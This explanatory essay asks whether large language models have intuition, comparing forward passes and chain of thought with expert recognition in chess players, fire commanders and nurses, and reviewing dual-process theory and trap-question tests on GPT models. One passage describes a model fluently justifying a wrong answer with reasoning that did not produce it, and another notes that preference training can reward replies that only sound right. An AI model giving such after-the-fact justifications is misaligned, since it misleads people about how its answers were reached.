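# Do large language models have intuition? How their quick competence compares with that of humans and animals

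## What people mean when they say a language model has intuition

Intuition, in the broadest sense, is arriving at a judgement without consciously working it out. A large language model (LLM, or simply "model") is a computer system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on such models. They answer many questions within seconds, often correctly, and even the people who build them can seldom explain how a particular answer came about. When a person answers quickly and correctly without being able to explain how, others call it intuition. Well-informed people disagree about whether the word also applies to models.

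The best-known statement in favour comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind these models. In his *Banquet speech* of 10 December, Hinton (2024) said that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". This is more cautious than it sounds, because modelling something can mean working the way it works or only producing similar results, and Hinton was speaking of neural networks in general, not just language models. The popular version, as stated on the blog Squishy Computer, is less cautious: "LLMs are Artificial Intuition, not Artificial Intelligence." The blog's reason is that a model takes a fixed number of computational steps to predict a piece of text and then stops. On this view, that leaves no room for reasoning but looks much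 like a gut feeling formed from past impressions.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues the other side in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports and knows exactly how a diagnosis tends to sound, but has never touched a body. A patient who found this out would lose faith in the advice, however soothing. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," he writes. His target is judgement, and he never denies models intuition by name, but in his comparison he uses the word only for humans, who bring "culturally shaped intuitions about harm and fairness" to moral questions. Hinton knows the objection, and in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) he complains that some scientists still call the models "just a statistical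 trick".

### How a model produces an answer

Both camps are describing the same machine, and they agree on most of how it runs.

Software first cuts the input text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the network layer by layer, and each layer recombines what the layer below has computed. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "fish and", for example, "chips" gets a high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. A simple rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the longer text goes through the network again. A reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred passes. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the picking rule matters more than people suppose. The model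 has learned a distribution of possible continuations, and each reply is one draw from it, so a different rule or a second try can give a different answer.

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. There can be a trillion of them, and nobody sets them by hand. In Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explains the method with a network that must tell pictures of birds from other pictures. It begins with random weights, so its answers are useless, such as 55 percent "bird" for a picture of a bird. One could change a single weight slightly, check a few hundred pictures to see whether the answers improve, keep the change if they do, and go on to the next weight. That would work, but it would take billions of years. Developers instead use backpropagation, which sends the error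 backwards through the network and works out for all the weights at once which way to move each of them, so that 55 percent becomes 55.001.

Text suits this method because every document already contains the right answers: the label for "fish and" is whatever word the author wrote next, so no human has to supply it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this guess-and-adjust cycle over trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good answers, then by rewarding replies that people prefer or that a checker can confirm, as in mathematics and programming. Lin stresses that this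 later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter on top.

After training, the weights stay fixed, so a model in ordinary use does not learn from its conversations as a person would. It can draw only on what it learned in training and the text it is currently given, unless the product it runs in retrieves more.

A single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, because the number of layers is fixed. Developers get around this limit by having the model write down intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before it answers. Each written step becomes part of the input for the passes that follow. Hinton, talking to Mounk, calls this "a kind of scratch pad for thinking". A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

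The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that did not write out its reasoning first immediately answered "sugar cube", then justified the answer line by line, claiming that a sugar cube, though white, looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, found that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and settled on the coffee bean. This single example, chosen to make a point, does not show how often quick answers go wrong, but it does show that a model can fluently justify an answer with reasoning that did not produce it.

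Half of the argument on the blog Squishy Computer also fails once a model writes out its steps. The fixed number of computational steps limits a single pass, but a model makes a new pass for each token it writes. Seven months after Hinton's speech, reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of human gold medallists. The rest of the blog's argument applies only to answers a model gives without written steps.

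### The older quarrel behind Hinton's remark

Hinton's contrast between intuition and reasoning began as a dispute about how to build AI, before language models existed. For most of the last century, the main approach was symbolic AI. Its researchers, guided by logic, wrote down facts and rules in a formal language and had the computer derive conclusions. The rival approach was to build networks that learn from examples. Most of the field thought this was hopeless, and by Hinton's account its journals rejected papers on it.

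Hinton told Mounk that symbolic AI researchers were wrong to start with reasoning. Human thought includes both slow, deliberate reasoning and immediate intuition, which normally takes no effort. Perception, movement and quick judgement evolved first, and many animals have them. Hinton says that once researchers solve those, reasoning can follow.

Hinton's favourite example is a choice between two absurd statements: all dogs are male and all cats are female, or the reverse. He says that most men in his culture immediately find the first more natural, and that women find it less obvious. No rule of logic gives that answer, but a neural network can. The network represents the word "cat" as a large set of active features, such as being alive, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. It represents "dog", "man" and "woman" as other sets, and the sets overlap to different degrees. The answer that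 feels right is the one with the greater overlap, and finding it takes no chain of inferences. The example is based on Hinton's own impression of how people respond, not on an experiment, but it shows that by intuition he means a judgement that comes from learned similarities.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, made the same point with days of the week. If a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by nearly the same numbers, then most of what it learns about one will hold for the other without further training. They took this as a hint that people reason mainly by quick, intuitive analogy, and that step-by-step logic came much later. They also reported that neural networks did best at tasks people find effortless, and that work on tasks needing a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". The remark at the banquet therefore combined a theory of what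 networks are like with a report on what they could not yet do well, and the report has quickly become outdated.

An earlier version of the theory did not depend on that weakness. *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (Hinton, 1988) describes a network that does much of its work in parallel as it settles into a stable state. Harder problems need several settlings in a row, and Hinton was tempted to identify the move from one to the next with a step in a "train of thought". Long experience in a domain would let the network represent the domain's regularities more compactly, so it could do more of the work in a single settling. This was how he explained a skill that once took conscious attention becoming automatic. The networks of 1988 worked quite differently from today's models, but a model's single forward pass roughly corresponds to one settling, and its chain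 of thought to the sequence of settlings.

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. Hinton answers that this describes a much cruder machine. A table of common phrases would be enough to guess "chips" after "fish and". But when the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, he argues, a system has to understand the question to predict that word really well, so training for prediction forces understanding. Lin partly agrees with both sides. In his view, "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but is a poor account of everything it can do. Models have what he calls functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the human kind that comes with a body and experience.

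Hinton's argument establishes that good prediction requires something that functions as understanding, but not that this is the same thing a person has. Likewise, a language model could have something that functions as intuition without having human intuition.

### Six senses and three cases

Dictionary definitions don't settle the question. Merriam-Webster defines intuition as direct knowledge "without evident rational thought and inference", and also as "quick and ready insight". Dictionary.com adds instinctive knowledge, and a hunch or unjustified belief, so an intuition may be no better than a guess. The first definition is also too broad, since a pocket calculator reaches its answers without evident rational thought and we don't say it has intuition. People who say a model has intuition usually mean something narrower, and there are at least six possible meanings.

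- Recognition learned from experience: someone who has met thousands of cases sees at a glance what kind of case this is.
- Fast thinking: the answer comes at once and without effort, which is what the dual-process theory in psychology calls System 1, as against the slow and effortful System 2.
- Knowledge one cannot explain: a person reliably gets something right and cannot tell anyone how.
- A feeling or seeming: something strikes a person as true, or as wrong, before there is any argument for it.
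- Inborn expectation: an animal or an infant acts on a fact about the world that it has had no chance to learn.
- A guide to search: an expert who faces far too many possibilities to check has a sense of which few deserve a look.

These come apart, and three cases help to keep them apart.

An experienced nurse walks past a bed and senses that the patient is getting worse, though the readings on the chart are still acceptable. If asked why, the nurse may be able to say only that "he doesn't look right". The judgement comes from years of seeing patients, but the nurse feels it as a worry.

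A newly hatched chick will not step over the edge of a drop, even though it has never fallen or seen another chick fall. Practice cannot explain this behavior, and it is hard to find out whether the chick feels anything at the edge.

The third case is a model that answers a hard question at once, with no written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model has to find the age and use it to find the element before it produces the first word of its reply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of such two-step questions right, and 34 percent of those with three steps. Later models go further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal test of a newer OpenAI model. Its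 author is fairly sure that the model did no hidden reasoning, since OpenAI's interface counted no reasoning tokens and the model still got some of the hardest questions wrong. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tested models on 43 sets of questions under the same restriction, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. Some of the questions test recall of facts, so the figure does not measure reasoning alone.

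The nurse would have intuition in most of the six senses, and the chick perhaps in only one or two. Deciding which senses apply to the model takes separate evidence for each, because a system could recognise patterns very well without feeling anything, or answer instantly without being able to guide a search.

With careful definitions, experiments on models, people and animals could show whether the word "intuition" is true of models. Even then, whether it is wise to use the word would depend on what listeners go on to believe and do. Suppose that software on the ward flags the nurse's patient, and a colleague says the system "has a bad feeling about bed four". If the software learned from thousands of past patients, the colleague is right in a sense. But a doctor who hears the phrase may think that something on the ward has noticed the patient's colour, or is worried, and may trust the alarm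 more or less than its record warrants. A word can also be strictly false of a machine and do no harm, because everyone who hears it knows how to take it.

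## Intuition as recognition learned from experience

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field of AI, wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On his account, a hunch like the nurse's starts with a cue in the situation, which gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). In their view, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill does the same kind of thing as a small child who can tell that an animal is a dog and not a cat, but can't list the marks of a dog.

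Simon's definition mentions neither feeling nor consciousness, so it does not rule out machines. Whether a machine can have intuition then depends on whether expert intuition is recognition, and on what experts have learned to recognise.

### What chess masters see

The evidence began with chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what masters do differently when they choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked no further ahead. But they considered good moves, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot then showed players a position for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores fell sharply below master level.

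In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master lost his advantage. He had done better on real positions because he was familiar with the ways pieces stand together in real games, not because he had a better memory in general.

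Players put the pieces back in quick bursts with pauses between them, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be one "chunk", a familiar group that the player remembers as a unit. A person can hold only about five chunks in mind, but if each contains four or five pieces, five chunks cover most of a board. In a further test the master recognised four of nine positions outright and did only slightly better on those (83 percent of pieces correct) than on the others (79 percent), so he wasn't recalling particular games. Later estimates are that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

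That study had only three players, and its result for random boards needed a small correction. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 such experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The advantage was roughly one extra piece for every 400 rating points, against about five on real positions. This fits the theory, because a player who knows more patterns will more often find one that occurs by chance on a random board. A computer simulation of the theory showed the same effect.

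### Fire commanders

Unlike a chess position, a fire keeps changing while the commander decides what to do. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one difficult incident, and examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. In over 80 percent of cases, the commander had recognised the situation as a typical one and taken the action that usually goes with it. The interviewers found evidence of commanders weighing two or more options against each other in less than 12 percent of cases.

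The commanders usually came up with one option, ran through it in their heads to see whether it would work, and altered it or moved on to another only if they spotted a problem. Klein's team had expected them to compare at least two options. In decisions like these, the course of action comes from recognition, and a short deliberate check follows.

These are the commanders' recollections of their own thinking, which are weak evidence of how they actually thought. The interviewers tried to compensate by probing first for deliberate comparison and accepting another description only when they found none. The study also doesn't report how often the commanders were right.

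One of its cases, retold in Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, shows how little the expert may know about the cue. A lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a fire in the corner of a living room, then moved the hose and tried again, but neither attempt had any effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room had become quieter and much hotter, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. A minute after they had gathered outside, the floor collapsed.

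### When experience teaches and when it misleads

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting confident but mistaken intuitions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed, but his feeling of certainty persisted. He and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree about most things, but found that they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

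They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where even a good player loses many hands. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet the conditions, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting doesn't either, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor had frequent hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread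 the disease himself.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, but neither condition requires anything unique to people. For the skill of predicting the next word, pretraining meets both better than any human career does. Text is full of regularities, from spelling and grammar to the order in which a doctor's letter presents a case or the line of code that usually follows another. After every guess, the model is given the word the author wrote, so the feedback is never ambiguous. It also gets far more practice than a person could. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 17,000 years to get through a trillion tokens, and developers train on several trillion. The model needs far more examples than a child does to learn to tell dogs from cats, but the volume of its practice makes up for this.

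However, this practice trains a model to predict what people write, while users mostly want to know what is true. Predicting what people write gives true answers only where writing follows the facts, as it does for the boiling point of water or the syntax of a programming language. There is nothing to learn about next year's price of a particular stock, yet text contains thousands of confident forecasts, from which a model can learn how a forecast sounds. In this situation, the model resembles Quattrociocchi's doctor, who knows only how diagnoses sound.

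Popular mistakes can give a model misleading feedback, as in the typhoid ward. If most authors repeat a myth, training rewards the model for predicting it, and no later outcome shows that the myth is wrong. Corrections are in the text too, so a model may well learn both versions and give one or the other depending on how someone words the question.

Some useful cues have not been written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and compiled a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A language model trained on the literature of the time would have lacked the unpublished signs and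 might have applied the adult signs to babies. The researchers later turned the list into a training programme for nurses, which made the knowledge available as text.

Later stages of training change the feedback. When developers reward answers that a checker can confirm, the feedback depends much more closely on whether the answer is right. When they reward replies that people prefer, a reply that only sounds right can earn the same reward as a correct one, which brings back some of the typhoid doctor's problem. The model's skill should therefore be uneven, as Kahneman and Klein found is normal in human experts. An auditor may be excellent at assessing unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends.

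### Sentences with the words taken out

On Simon's account, chess masters match patterns too, so the common complaint that language models merely match patterns is hardly an insult. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), the psychologist Gary Lupyan and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas tested how far pattern matching can go. They took ordinary passages and replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words with random strings that look pronounceable but resemble no English word. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed", then asked models to translate the result back into English.

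One of their nonsense sentences is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, it could be about a man eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book. When it appeared in a paragraph of similar nonsense, a language model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Another passage came from a sports article published the same day, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. The figures 88 and 884 were still in the text, and the model correctly identified them as a football player's catches and yards. It also worked out that the team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. But it changed the Steelers to the Giants, and seven years of relative mediocrity to seasons of steady growth. Both changes are plausible for such an article but wrong, and a system that works by recognising the typical case will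 tend to make such mistakes.

A single clue can make a large difference. The researchers disguised an online post by someone who had bought Dutch breakfast bacon and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a worry about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 translated the post as a question about whether Dutch smoked beef, shelved with the sandwich meats, could be eaten straight from the packet. This is close to Simon's definition of intuition, because the cue gave o3 access to stored knowledge about Dutch food, which supplied the answer.

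Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present a handful of worked examples and a rough similarity score for 150 passages, with the full results still to come. They believe that people do worse than models at this task, but they give no human scores. In one example, they replaced every content word of a passage about American federal law with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro recovered the legal principle and even the name of the state, Massachusetts, which nothing in the blanked text identifies. The model had probably seen the passage or a similar court case, so memory may have helped it there, but memory can't explain the result for the sports article.

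The experiment complements the one with random chess boards, in which Chase and Simon kept the pieces but scrambled their arrangement, and most of the master's advantage disappeared. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced words with nonsense while keeping the arrangement, and the models retained much of their ability. In both cases the learner has picked up how things go together, beyond storing past examples.

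So it is fair to call what the models do pattern-matching, but not "merely" pattern-matching. They can handle an invented word like "dwushed", which they could not have looked up or repeated from memory. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that human thought is largely pattern-matching too. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistake 798 for an odd one. This is good evidence that people rely on resemblance even when they know a rule. It doesn't show that people and models have learned the same patterns, and calling a chess master, a toddler and a language model all pattern-matchers doesn't explain how they differ.

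### The Dreyfus brothers and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought the difference lay in how the patterns were acquired. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) follows a learner through five stages, with driving as one example. The novice applies a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner listens to the engine, whose sound words cannot fully describe. The competent driver has to decide what to pay attention to and feels responsible for the result, so he is relieved after taking a curve safely and shaken after a skid. The proficient driver sees at once that he is going too fast for a wet curve, but must still decide whether to brake. The expert slows down without having to decide.

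Feelings matter in Dreyfus's account because successes and failures that the learner cares about strengthen some responses and weaken others, until the learner no longer relies on rules. A learner who stays detached and won't accept risk stops improving. On this view, intuition is a skill that the body acquires through involvement in situations, and it can't be separated from them.

The brothers originally aimed their argument at symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, argued that common sense is mostly know-how. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns how to handle typical cases, and there may be no underlying theory for a programmer to write down. Symbolic AI did stall on common sense, much as they said. The same argument is now used in favor of language models. *Why the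 Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) applies it to Cook Ding, the master butcher of an ancient Chinese story, whose knife work no list of if-then rules could reproduce. The paper argues that the most valuable abilities of language models are likewise the ones that rules can't capture.

The Dreyfuses recognized that their main objection did not apply to networks that learn from examples, and they used such networks to argue against Simon. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) rejected the idea that an expert keeps tens of thousands of past situations in memory and looks up the most similar. They asked in what respect the situations must be similar, and who decides. In a neural network, experience changes the strengths of the connections without storing each case separately. Language models fit this account better than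 they fit Simon's.

Still, the brothers expected networks to fail, because any two things are alike in countless ways and nothing makes a network learn the similarities that matter to people. They illustrated this with a story they call a legend. The army trained an early network to recognise tanks half hidden among trees, and it did well, even on pictures it had not seen before. On a fresh set of photographs it failed completely. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise shadows.

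Dreyfus thought that having a body solves this problem for people in three ways. The inborn structure of the brain limits which similarities a person can respond to. The shape of the body determines what a person encounters early and often, such as things within reach. What satisfies the person determines what counts as success. He concluded in 2002 that creatures without bodies would strike us as "hopelessly stupid".

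That prediction has failed. Language models that have never touched anything group things much as people do, as the question about Dutch meat shows. Dreyfus's argument still helps to explain why. He was right that a network needs some source for the similarities people see between things, but he overlooked the possibility that text could be one. People with bodies wrote that text about what was within reach, what hurt and what satisfied them, and they used categories they had already formed, such as chairs, debts and insults. A network that learns to predict their sentences picks up many of those categories without having had their experiences.

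Later writers in the same tradition have changed the argument. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that the engineering works but denies that anything is at stake for the model. A model can assign one reading of a situation a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, but on Shakeri's view it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. This is no longer a claim about performance, so no performance could refute it. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' fluent but false statements to the same lack of involvement in the world. Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer a simpler explanation for many of these errors, which is that the model answers as usual even where its training provided no reliable cue.

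*Transforming Agency* (2024) points out that engineers already use the same kind of network to control robots, which learn from images and movement. That would meet the part of the Dreyfus objection about bodies. The part about caring is harder to meet, since Dreyfus's chess players feel their mistakes in the pit of the stomach.

### How much intuition text contains

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ron Sun makes the most direct case that reading could be enough to acquire intuition. He grants that a single sentence may not capture an intuition, but a vast number of sentences from different people may together capture a great many, along with the common sense about objects and other minds on which intuition relies. People get their intuitions from repeated experience, which training also supplies. Sun answers the objection that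 text is not the world by arguing that each person's world is a mixture of sensory and linguistic experience, so a sharp separation between the two is unjustified. He wrote before reasoning models, and his further claim that language models capture little beyond intuition is now outdated, though his argument about learning intuition from text is not.

The natural reply is that text records only the results of intuition. Sun partly agrees, accepting that the process leading up to an intuition is often beyond language. A report on the lieutenant's fire will include his order to leave, and the heat and the quiet if somebody thought to ask him. It won't include the many ordinary fires that taught him how a burning living room normally feels and sounds, because hardly anyone writes those up. Klein's team deliberately asked about unusual incidents, partly because people remember them better. Text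 covers exceptions much better than ordinary cases, but an expert's sense that something is off depends on the ordinary cases.

The reply proves less than it seems to. Results carry information about what produced them, and the nonsense-word experiment shows that a model can infer much of what is missing from how the rest fits together. Cues also get into text when someone draws them out, as the researchers did with the nurses. But text still leaves out whatever nobody has put into words, such as the exact sound of a straining engine. Sun's point about the wall doesn't help here, because a model that learns from text alone has access to only one side of it, while a person has access to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, who say such a model has "instrumental knowledge",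 meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a person's grounded understanding.

In Simon's sense, then, a language model has intuition. A question serves as the cue, the weights hold something learned in training that matches it, and the model answers without searching through alternatives. It acquired this ability much as the chess master did, through long practice on something regular with reliable feedback. But the model practised on sentences people had written, and its feedback was the next word, whereas the lieutenant practised on fires and saw what they did next.

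This affects when a model's quick answers deserve trust. Its immediate sense that a clause in a contract is unusual deserves a good deal of trust, because contracts are text and the model has read a great many of them. Its immediate sense of whether a floor will hold deserves much less, because the person typing the description may have left out a cue such as the quiet. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noticed in 1992 that even skilled people give unreliable answers when they have only a verbal description of a situation, and that the answers change with the wording. A model that works from text alone always has to rely on such descriptions.

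## Fast thinking, trap questions and answers given without written steps

An expert's quick answers can be good because of long practice. Psychologists also use "intuition" more broadly, for any fast, effortless thinking, whether or not it comes from much practice. An educated adult knows at once what half of $100 is, but most people have to stop and work out a 15 percent tip on a bill of $46.80. Dual-process theory treats these as two kinds of thinking, and Kahneman's 2011 book made their names, System 1 and System 2, familiar outside psychology.

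Many people now apply the distinction between System 1 and System 2 to AI. They say that a model that answers straight away has only System 1, and that a reasoning model adds System 2 by writing out a chain of thought. "On the surface, current-day LLMs are System 1 thinkers," wrote Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They meant that a forward pass runs automatically and in one direction, with no chance to reconsider. A review with the same title agrees that models can mimic both systems, but leaves open whether the processes behind their errors resemble the human ones. Judging the claim requires a clear definition of the two systems, and psychologists disagree about that more than the popular version suggests.

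### What makes thinking System 1

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for a distinction that about a dozen theories had drawn in different words. Popular accounts then merged the theories and described System 1 as fast, unconscious, associative and biased, and System 2 as slow, conscious, logical and correct. Evans and Stanovich (2013) reject this description in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Both have given up the labels because the fast processes don't form a single system and the listed properties don't always occur together. They now use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, though most writing on language models still uses the older names.

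On their account, only two features define the difference. Type 2 processing uses working memory, the small store in which people hold things while thinking about them, and it lets them suppose something is so without believing it. Type 1 processing needs no working memory and runs by itself once triggered. Type 1 processing is usually fast, but speed isn't part of the definition, and a person can also reason quickly and carelessly.

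Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent mistake about the theory is to blame Type 1 processing for all bad thinking and credit Type 2 with all good thinking. Quick responses serve people well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, which meets much the same conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an expert. They go wrong in a hostile environment, where useful cues are missing or somebody, such as an advertiser, has arranged them to exploit people who react without thinking.

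The evidence for two types of thinking comes partly from experiments on logic. Participants were told that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but 71 percent said it did, because that conclusion is true. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich. Under time pressure, or while memorising something else, people rely even more on whether they believe the conclusion and even less on whether it follows. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the pressure only made the task harder, people would guess at random instead.

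### The bat and the ball

The best-known trap question in this research is a short arithmetic problem. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball, and people have to give the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents, though most people say 10 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. With the ball at *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, and *x* = 0.05. The algebra is easy, but it is hard to notice that it's needed, because $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and ten cents.

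The problem is one of three questions in the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In another, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, though "100" comes to mind first. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, not day 24. According to *Slower is not always better*, the test was meant to show whether people can resist a tempting answer and reflect.

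Most people who end up answering a trap question correctly had already given the correct answer on their first try, according to experiments reviewed in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023). The traditional view is that everyone first thinks of 10 cents, and that the people who get it right stop, check and correct themselves. To test this, the experiments ask participants for the first answer that comes to mind, against a deadline and often while holding something else in memory. Participants then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. Deliberation rarely corrects a wrong first answer. In one of the largest studies, which covered many classic traps, making deliberation difficult lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent.

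De Neys concludes that System 1 can often produce both the tempting answer and the correct one. He also finds a gap in the traditional theory, in which System 2 steps in when the quick answer is wrong, because something must first notice the error. The usual explanation is that System 2 notices it by comparing the quick answer with its own, but System 2 must already have been at work to have an answer. De Neys acknowledges a limit to his own evidence. The theory sets no time at which intuition ends and deliberation begins, so a defender can always reply that participants deliberated briefly before their first answer.

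Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, go further and argue that reasoning is itself a special kind of intuition, about whether something is a good reason for something else. They argue that people evolved it mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, so someone who thinks alone tends to collect support for a first hunch instead of testing it. They write that dual-process theories are "in retreat" in the psychology of reasoning, even though many other fields have taken them up.

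If they are right, a chain of thought may only justify a bad first answer rather than correct it, as when the model explained why a sugar cube is dark.

### Two hundred new traps

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski ran the first large comparison of models and people on such questions. Earlier researchers had given GPT-3 Frederick's own three questions, which had probably appeared in its training text with the answers, so Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 200 new ones. Of these, 150 followed the form of Frederick's questions, 50 for each, with different objects and numbers, such as a potato and a camera that together cost $1.40, or a colony of bats that doubles daily until it fills a cave. The other 50 were semantic illusions, which need no mathematics but contain a false assumption that is easy to miss. One was about the artist who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona,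 but people overlook the error because the name Antoni Gaudí comes to mind so readily.

They recruited 500 people online, gave each of them four of the questions, and dropped the 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. They gave all 200 questions to a series of OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and sorted the answers into correct ones, tempting wrong ones and other mistakes. If a model fell for a semantic illusion, they checked separately whether it knew the relevant fact, such as where the church is. If it didn't, they counted the answer among the other mistakes.

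| | Reflection problems: correct | Reflection problems: tempting wrong answer | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (a late version) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest models rarely fell into the traps, because they didn't understand the questions. Asked when the bats had half filled their cave, GPT-1 answered "a lot". As the models grew, they gave fewer nonsensical answers and more tempting wrong ones, and GPT-3 gave the tempting answers more often than people did on both kinds of question. ChatGPT almost never gave them on the reflection problems.

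ChatGPT also usually wrote out steps, whereas GPT-3 had replied in a phrase or a sentence. Steps appeared in 97 percent of ChatGPT's answers to the reflection problems with GPT-3.5, and in about 85 percent with GPT-4. To find out whether the steps made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues first told GPT-3 to use algebra, and it then always wrote out steps. Its share of correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent, and its share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. However, its share of other mistakes nearly tripled, because it often set up the algebra badly. So the written steps did more to keep GPT-3 from giving the tempting answer than to get it to the right one.

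Hagendorff and colleagues then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. GPT-3.5 did about as well as before. GPT-4 dropped from 95 or 96 percent correct (the paper gives both figures) to 88, and gave the tempting answer to one question in ten. It still did more than twice as well as people who could take their time. They conclude that these models have "well-developed intuitions", though they use such words for convenience and don't mean to equate models with people.

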